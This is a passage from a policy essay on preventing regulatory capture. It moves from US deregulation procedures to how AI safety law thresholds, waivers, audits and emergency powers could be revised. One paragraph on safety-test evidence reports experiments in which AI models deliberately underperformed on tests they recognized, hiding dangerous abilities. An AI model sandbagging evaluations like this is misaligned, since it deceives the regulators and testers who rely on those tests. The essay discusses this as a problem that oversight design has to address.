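Under these two decisions, courts are better at catching bad evidence than bad priorities. The battery agency could probably adopt inspections every two years by saying openly that it now gave more weight to cost. But it would risk losing in court if it relied on the claim that detectors "rarely fail" while its own records showed the opposite.

Judges still enforce the government's duty to give reasons for its rules. In November 2026 a federal judge struck down a rule that limited how long foreign students and journalists could stay in the United States. According to Republic World's *US Judge Strikes Down Trump Administration Rule Restricting Stays for Foreign Students*, the government had not properly weighed costs against benefits or considered less restrictive options. The case concerned immigration, but the same law governs most safety rules. Court review can also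 be quick, as the judge had put the rule on hold within two months of its publication.

Court review can be slow, and it burdens agencies that want to tighten a rule as much as those that want to loosen one. Its future strength is also uncertain, because the Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may cancel an agency's rule for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the Court decides they may not, a neighbour who successfully challenged the two-yearly inspection interval might get the old inspections back only at the warehouse next door.

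### Repeals without public comment

Agencies must normally publish a proposed repeal and take public comments before they repeal a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* describes an exception for "good cause", which applies when comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House told agencies to use this exception to repeal rules that were plainly unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. The White House argued that enforcing an unlawful rule is against the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary if the law requires the repeal.

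People often disagree about whether a rule is unlawful, and comments can show an agency that it has misread the law. Bloomberg Tax's *Loper Bright Doesn't Allow Abuse of the 'Good Cause' Exception* argues that the Supreme Court's decisions do not justify using the exception this way. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation thinks the campaign may succeed, partly because the Court told judges in one of those decisions, *Loper Bright* (2024), to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Even the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The deregulation machine hits bureaucratic resistance*, written by a supporter of deregulation, called the plan an ambitious test, because agencies have typically used the exception to adopt rules quickly.

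The Department of Energy repealed its definition of a showerhead six days after the memorandum, without taking comments. No court appears to have ruled by December 2026 on whether the memorandum's approach is lawful. Rulings on related shortcuts point in different directions:

- In the air conditioner case, the court found that the department had also broken the general law on agency procedure.
- In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) struck down an efficiency standard for stoves because the Biden administration had issued it without advance notice or a chance to comment. The department had used a fast procedure meant for rules that nobody disputes, although many states had opposed a similar proposal, as KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens* reports.
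- In November a judge in Washington let the Department of Labor finalize a six-year-old proposal on union disclosure without a new round of comments, according to Brill (2026), in *DOL Prevails Over AFL-CIO's Union Disclosure Rule Challenge*.

The right to comment protects whoever opposes a change, and in the stove case it helped the opponents of a stricter rule.

### Funded public advocates

When a state regulator decides how much an electricity company may charge, the company sends lawyers and accountants to argue for higher rates. Most American states therefore fund a consumer advocate, an office that hires its own experts and argues for households in the same hearings. The office deals with the problem Olson described, because no household has to spend a week reading documents to save a few dollars.

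*The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2014) found that regulators allowed electricity companies lower returns in states with a consumer advocate. States that create an advocate may already be tougher on utilities, so the advocate may not account for the whole difference. The link is clearer in Florida, where Stephen Littlechild, formerly Britain's electricity regulator, found that settlements negotiated by the state's public counsel accounted for most of customers' savings from rate cuts (*Stipulated Settlements, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida*, 2009).

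These studies are about prices, which customers see on their bills. A safety advocate would have to show the value of accidents that did not happen. An advocate whose job was to keep bills low might support fewer inspections. A safety advocate would therefore need a different mandate, as well as engineers who could check the industry's claims.

Advocates also depend on government funding. In 1978 Congress authorized an office to help the public take part in the federal energy regulator's decisions, but the office did not open until 2021. An industry that expects to lose arguments to an advocate can lobby against the advocate's funding.

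### Limits on changing sides

An official who hopes for a job in the industry may regulate it leniently, and a former official can use old contacts to lobby. Governments therefore restrict officials' moves into industry. For example, senior American officials generally may not lobby their old agency for a year after they leave.

Officials sometimes favor firms that may later hire them, but not always. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But an official can impress future employers by being tough. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that government lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, although those who joined firms specializing in defending such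 cases in Washington had not.

Some federal post-employment restrictions apply only to staff paid above a certain salary. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) found an unusual number of salaries just below that threshold, which suggests that some regulators gave up pay to keep their later job options open. Those regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules, so the restriction did not cover some of the people it was most needed for.

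Stricter employment limits make it harder to hire people who know the industry. In *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011), Law and Long found that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws had less expertise. An agency with fewer experts may rely more on what firms tell it. None of these studies shows that an employment limit kept a particular safety rule from being weakened.

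### Public logs of meetings

A meeting log records who met officials, when, and about what. Opponents of a change can use it to learn when they need to respond, and it may embarrass officials who hear from only one side.

Meeting logs made it possible to count the banks' meetings on the Volcker Rule and to calculate what share of EU meetings on simplification were with businesses. But the logs did not stop regulators from deleting the Volcker Rule's appendix, and nothing suggests that the logs were the reason Parliament and the Council kept the registration of some AI systems.

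People cannot tell which claims to check from a log that gives only names and dates. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a federal appeals court let the EPA hold meetings after the comment period on a rule for coal plants, but said that important information from those meetings had to go into the public file. If the battery association had repeated in a meeting that detectors "rarely fail", neighbours could have used this kind of record to answer the claim. Keeping such a record takes staff time and makes people somewhat less candid, and some may switch to informal conversations to avoid it.

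### Sunset clauses

Romano favours wider use of sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. The threat of expiry makes reviews hard to ignore. Agencies often fall behind when a law requires reviews but sets no penalty for missing them. The Department of Energy must review its efficiency standards every six years, but by 2021 it was late with 33 rulemakings, equivalent to about half of its standards.

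The drawback of a sunset clause is that supporters of a federal law need the House, the Senate and the president to agree to renew it. Normally, opponents need all three to agree to repeal it. If each independently has an 80% chance of supporting the law, the chance of renewal is only about 51% (0.8³). Without a sunset clause, the chance that all three would agree to repeal the law is under 1% (0.2³).

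American rules required high-risk chemical plants to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists, and the law behind the rules was due to expire in July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme lapsed. Opponents had too little support to repeal the programme, but they could end it by blocking the extension because the law had an expiry date.

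Governments can also use sunset clauses to weaken rules deliberately. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to add conditional expiry dates to certain energy regulations, and the Department of Energy cited the order when it announced its rollbacks. Regular reviews also take a lot of legislators' time. Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976 and many states followed, but some later suspended or repealed theirs.

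### Do the same safeguards protect bad rules?

The main objection to these safeguards is that they make mistakes harder to fix. Romano argues that laws passed in response to a crisis are often badly designed, and someone who agrees will not want to make them more permanent.

Supporters reply that affected firms can challenge a bad standard in court when the agency adopts it, and that Congress can change it later. Congress sometimes acts quickly, as it did when it voided three efficiency standards in 2025. Supporters also argue that stability helps firms. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project warns that a sudden repeal would waste manufacturers' investments and let foreign competitors undercut them. This argument is fair for firms that have already paid to comply, but it applies equally to a mistaken standard. The legal remedies are also limited, because a court challenge at adoption cannot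 use evidence that appears years later, and Congress seldom has time for one faulty rule.

The objection is much stronger against some safeguards than others. Suppose an agency wants to loosen ten rules. Six of the changes would each cost the public $50 million, and the other four are corrections that would each save the public $50 million. A complete ban on loosening rules prevents $300 million of harm and blocks $200 million of benefits, for a net gain of $100 million. If courts instead require the agency to give reasons for each change, and this stops two-thirds of the harmful changes but only a quarter of the corrections, the net gain is $150 million.

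If only three of the ten changes were harmful, the ban would leave the public $200 million worse off, while the duty to give reasons would still leave it about $12 million better off. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often courts stop harmful changes rather than useful ones. But a complete ban makes sense only if most attempts to loosen a rule are harmful, whereas a duty to give reasons can be worthwhile even if most are not.

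A ban on weakening rules could have an exception for proven mistakes. A bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in August 2026 would let the Department of Energy weaken an efficiency standard if it had "clear and convincing evidence" that this was necessary. That is a demanding standard of proof, but one reason the bill would accept, keeping foreign competitors out of the American market, has nothing to do with whether the original standard was a mistake.

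## How could AI safety laws be revised without being captured?

An AI safety law needs regular updates because developers need less computing each year to build a model of a given capability. If a legislature forbade changes to the law's text to stop the industry from weakening it, the law would still protect people less over time. The difficulty is to allow updates without making it easy for the industry to weaken the law.

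### A threshold that stays the same

California's SB 53 applies only to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Suppose a model trained with exactly that amount can give dangerous help with biological weapons. Better training methods will let later developers reach the same capability with less. If the computing needed falls threefold a year, then after *t* years such a model needs

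10^26 ÷ 3^*t* operations

which is about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A developer that trains nothing larger then escapes the law, even though its model is as capable as the original one. If the computing needed falls sixfold a year, the figure after two years is about 2.8 × 10^24.

Nobody knows the exact rate. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves "on the order of 400% per year". If that means each operation achieves five times as much as a year earlier, the model would need 4 × 10^24 operations after two years, which is between the other two results. Ball gives this as a rough figure, not a measurement, and the rate may differ between fields such as biology and programming. The EU's threshold for the most advanced models, 10^25 operations, would cover the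 same model for longer, but only for about 25 months at the threefold rate and 15 months at the sixfold rate.

This is policy drift. A ban on weakening standards, like the one that applies to American appliance standards, would not prevent it, because the rule can come to cover fewer of the dangerous models without anyone raising the threshold. A ban on all amendments would be worse, since it would also stop legislators from lowering the threshold.

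A fixed threshold can also drift towards covering too much. Ball points out that today's most advanced models will soon be ordinary, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may lack the means to comply. A threshold in dollars has a similar effect. SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A firm with $307 million in revenue today will cross the revenue threshold in ten years if it only grows with the economy, at 5% a year including inflation. The two kinds of drift do not cancel out, because both conditions must be met. A small firm with a dangerous model does not need a framework, even if it trains with more than 10^26 operations.

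Ball would regulate companies instead of models. He notes that many computing thresholds would have missed early "reasoning" models, which were plainly among the most advanced. Developers had improved these models through extra training after the main training run. A large developer could not avoid Ball's rules by training more efficiently, because they would cover all its models, including those it uses only internally. A new company with a cheap but dangerous model might still avoid them.

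### The updating powers that exist

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. But the definitions are in the statute, so the training compute threshold stays at 10^26 operations unless the legislature changes it. A developer that benefits from an outdated threshold only has to persuade legislators not to act on the recommendation.

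The EU's power is stronger because the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the AI Act's text as of July 2026. A model above the threshold is also only presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no such risk. The developer has to base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

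The duty to update leaves open whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a smaller model can now be as dangerous as a larger one used to be. Cheaper hardware could be a reason to raise it, if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models. Developers could therefore use the clause to argue for a higher threshold. The duty also has no deadline. The yearly review in the European Commission's *Article 112* covers only the banned practices and the high-risk uses in Annex III, and the first general review of the Act is not due until August 2029.

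If the Commission proposes a new threshold, it takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, either can also take this power away from the Commission at any time. An industry that had won over the Commission would therefore still fail to get a weaker threshold if Parliament or the Council objected. But the same procedure applies to a stricter threshold, so an industry that had won over only the Council could block one.

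The rules for Annex III distinguish more clearly between adding and removing protection. To add a high-risk use, the Commission must show that it is at least as risky as those already listed. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce overall protection. These tests apply only to the Commission, so Parliament and the Council did not have to meet them when they postponed the duties for every use in Annex III.

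The Commission can also change what the Act covers in practice by issuing guidance. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission raised the indicative threshold for counting a model as general-purpose from 10^22 operations in a working paper to 10^23 in the final guidelines. The increase may well have been sensible, and the lower figure was only a draft. But a safeguard that applies only to formal amendments would not cover a similar change to guidance already in use.

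### What the EU's first yearly review found

The European Commission finished its first yearly review of the AI Act's bans and list of high-risk uses (Annex III) in May 2026. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) drew on consultations with member governments, 547 responses from the public and organizations, and a database of 3,791 AI incidents and hazards. Most respondents did not support removing any ban or high-risk use. Of the 409 responses from organizations, 150 came from companies and 93 from associations, compared with 56 from civil society groups.

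The review found that the existing bans did not cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The omnibus then closed this gap. The Commission left Annex III unchanged, mainly because nobody yet had experience applying the high-risk duties, but it listed several uses to watch, such as chatbots that offer mental health support.

The review looked for harm that the Act had missed, as well as costs it could cut. But it was slow. Its incident data ended in May 2025, almost a year before the report came out. At the sixfold rate, the computing power needed for a given capability would have fallen by more than 80% in that time. The incident database relied mostly on media coverage, and its summaries were often too short to show whether the Act covered an incident.

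Outside advisers could make later reviews harder to capture. The Act's Advisory Forum has both commercial and non-commercial members. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Forum elected one co-chair from each group, an executive at an AI analytics company and a digital rights campaigner. That gives civil society a more equal place than it had in the Commission's meetings on simplification. But neither the Forum nor the Scientific Panel can change the Act, and the Commission decides how to respond to the Panel's alerts.

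Updating a threshold also helps little if developers misreport how much computing power they use. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society organizations warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### Six designs and three tests

A good procedure for revising AI laws should still work if the industry has captured the regulator, if the original rule was an honest mistake, and if AI capability suddenly changes. The table applies these three tests to six designs. The entries are judgements, because most of these designs have not been part of any AI law long enough to provide evidence.

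| Design | Captured regulator | Honest mistake in the rule | Sudden change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening is easier than loosening | Cannot easily loosen the rule, but can let it drift | Hard to remove a useless duty | Regulator can act at once |
| Independent evidence before relief | Has to contradict published findings | Evidence can reveal the mistake | Old evidence may mislead |
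| Waivers expire and are public | Can renew them, but others can object | Firms get relief while the agency fixes the rule | A waiver can outlast the facts behind it |
| Incidents trigger reviews | Has to explain publicly why it changes nothing | Finds missing duties more readily than useless ones | Starts only after something goes wrong |
| Federal law sets only a minimum | States can still be stricter | Cannot undo a bad state rule | Any state can act first |
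| Firms do not choose their auditors | Helps little if the regulator picks lenient ones | Auditors can report useless tests | Specialists may update their tests quickly |

### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from international banking rules, which make banks hold more capital when their assets are riskier. He proposes rules for models that developers use inside their own companies. The usual level of safeguards would depend on measurements over the preceding weeks or months, but controls such as network isolation would tighten immediately if a model crossed a danger threshold announced in advance. Mehta thinks the slower measurements make the system harder to game, while the immediate trigger lets it respond to a sudden jump in capability.

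A legislature could apply this idea to the thresholds in AI laws, though Mehta does not. The legislature might let an agency immediately lower a computing threshold for six months, but require public comments and a full assessment before the agency could make the change permanent or raise the threshold.

That would not help if a captured agency did nothing, so the statute could make the threshold fall automatically, for instance by a factor of three every year, unless the agency published evidence for a different rate. The industry would then have to win an argument to keep the threshold where it was. The formula could also be wrong. If the true rate were sixfold, the threshold would be four times too high after two years. If it were only twofold, the threshold would be less than half what it should be, and the law would cover some models the legislature had not meant to regulate.

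A more complicated formula can build in drift. Mehta measures a model's risk by multiplying its effective training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can affect. He sets both scores relative to the highest level in the industry. If a rival released a system that could act twice as independently, an existing model's independence score could fall from 1 to 0.5, although the model would be no less dangerous. Mehta regards this as an advantage because it keeps attention on the leading systems, but a fixed scale would be better for a safety law.

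Mehta would also review the system's reporting requirements at least once a year, with a faster procedure when a new type of risk appears. The EU's yearly review has no such faster procedure. In autumn 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their safeguards in response, but the Act does not require the Commission to ask whether the incidents revealed a gap in the rules. A law could require the regulator to answer that question publicly within, say, 90 days of a serious incident. Romano's warning about crisis laws applies here, so it would be sensible for any emergency change to expire after a year unless the regulator confirmed it through the normal procedure. The drawback is that the industry would know when to lobby against the change.

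### Evidence and waivers

The omnibus contains a useful model for granting relief. It lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's duties for regulated products, such as medical devices, but only where another EU law gives equal or better protection and overall protection does not fall. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027. Making relief depend on the level of protection lets one good safeguard replace another, which a simple ban on weaker rules might not.

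But the condition does not specify who must provide the evidence, so the Commission could rely on manufacturers' claims. The EU could strengthen it by requiring the Scientific Panel to publish an opinion before the Commission grants relief. The Commission could still disagree, but it would have to do so openly, and a court could compare its reasons with the opinion.

Evidence from safety tests needs particular care because a model that seems unable to do something dangerous may be hiding the ability. Mehta cites experiments in which AI models deliberately did worse on tests they recognized. He would give more weight to testers who are independent and have more access. In his illustrative figures, an hour of testing with full access to a model's internals counts as one hour, while an hour with access only to its answers counts as 0.2. A developer that supported a request for relief with 1,000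 hours of answers-only testing would get credit for 200, even if the testers were fully independent. This would stop developers from replacing good evidence with a lot of weak evidence, but a regulator would have to set weights that match how much each kind of testing reveals.

Waivers for AI developers also need a different time limit from waivers for factories. Ball notes that developers update some models almost weekly. A two-year waiver from outside testing could end up covering a system that behaved quite differently from the one the agency had examined. The waiver should end on a fixed date or when the model gains a listed capability, whichever comes first. To renew it, a developer would have to submit new evidence. The agency would publish the application and the reasons for its decision, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

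### Who checks the developers

Auditors can make it harder for a developer to hide evidence that a rule needs tightening. But an auditor that needs the developer's business has a reason to be lenient, as Bullock warned about Anthropic's draft bill.

Ball proposes a voluntary system in which the government authorizes several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that join would be protected from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Ball wants the bodies to compete so that they can try different methods, and he includes safeguards meant to keep them from competing by lowering their standards.

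How the government pays private regulators also matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, built a mathematical model in which private regulators decide how much to invest in testing, and AI companies observe this before deciding whether to develop AI safely. In the model, paying regulators only for the violations they catch discourages good testing. Companies behave safely when they see that a regulator tests well, so that regulator pays for testing but catches no violations and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend always paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe conduct they should have caught.

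A simplified version shows what this requires. Suppose good testing costs *c* and deters all unsafe conduct, while poor testing costs nothing and deters none. The government pays a fee *g* but withholds it if it discovers that the regulator missed something, which happens with probability *d*. Good testing earns *g* − *c* and poor testing earns *g*(1 − *d*) on average, so good testing pays better only if

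*g* × *d* > *c*.

With a fee of $3 million and a cost of $1 million, the government has to discover more than a third of the failures. It cannot do this without its own experts, and Bova and colleagues stress that private regulators do not replace the government's ability to monitor AI. The result comes from a model, not a trial with real auditors.

Their payment scheme could work alongside a rule that developers may not choose their auditors. An agency could license several auditors, assign them by lot and pay them from a levy on developers. Drawing lots would stop a captured agency from giving a favoured developer the most lenient auditor, but not from licensing only lenient ones. It would also reduce the competition that Ball wants. Some auditors may need staff who have worked for AI companies. Mehta would let developers' employees serve on the groups that respond to reported dangers,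 but would require them to step aside when the group discussed their own employer.

A federal minimum standard is another check on a captured regulator, because states could set stricter rules if the federal agency let its own weaken. Mehta mentions that the United States tightened its policy on which financial firms count as important to the whole system in 2023, and that a 2026 proposal would partly reverse this. If federal AI rules similarly changed with each administration, stricter state laws would limit how far protection could fall.

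### False alarms, lasting mistakes and hostile governments

If a regulator can tighten rules quickly, it will sometimes do so for no good reason. For example, a rule restricting every model that passed Anthropic's quick biology tests would have caused many false alarms if most of those models were safe.

Regulators have to weigh the cost of acting on a false alarm against the harm prevented by acting on a real one. Suppose a six-month restriction costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm if the alarm is real. The restriction is worthwhile if more than one alarm in ten is real. If only one in 20 is real, the regulator should wait for a second test. These figures are invented, and the actual share of real alarms is unknown. Frequent false alarms would also make developers less willing to report incidents, so the law would need penalties for hiding incidents.

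When a safety law is hard to loosen, its mistakes are more likely to last for years. A required test may become useless, as the detector in the battery rule did, while developers still spend safety staff's time on it. Allowing replacements that give equal protection would solve this if people could measure protection, but they will often disagree about it, for instance when a new test finds more cyberattack skills but fewer biological ones. A duty that protects nobody has no useful replacement, so the law also needs a way to remove it. It would be reasonable to let the agency remove such a duty if independent testers found no benefit from it and the agency published their results.

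The hardest objection, which Bullock also took seriously, is that a government could use emergency powers to punish a company it dislikes. Requiring rules to apply equally to all developers would help, but so few companies develop the most advanced models that a general rule can still single one out. If one company trains with 3 × 10^26 operations and its rivals with 10^26, a new duty that starts at 2 × 10^26 affects only that company.

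A court could stop some abuses of emergency orders if the agency had to show promptly that a model had crossed a danger threshold published in advance. The law could also require an independent panel to confirm the finding before an order could last more than a few days. But both checks take time and need evidence that outsiders can examine, and both time and evidence may be scarce after a sudden jump in capability. A legislature that trusts its regulator less can make emergency orders expire sooner, but then a developer with a truly dangerous model also has less time to wait before the order lapses.
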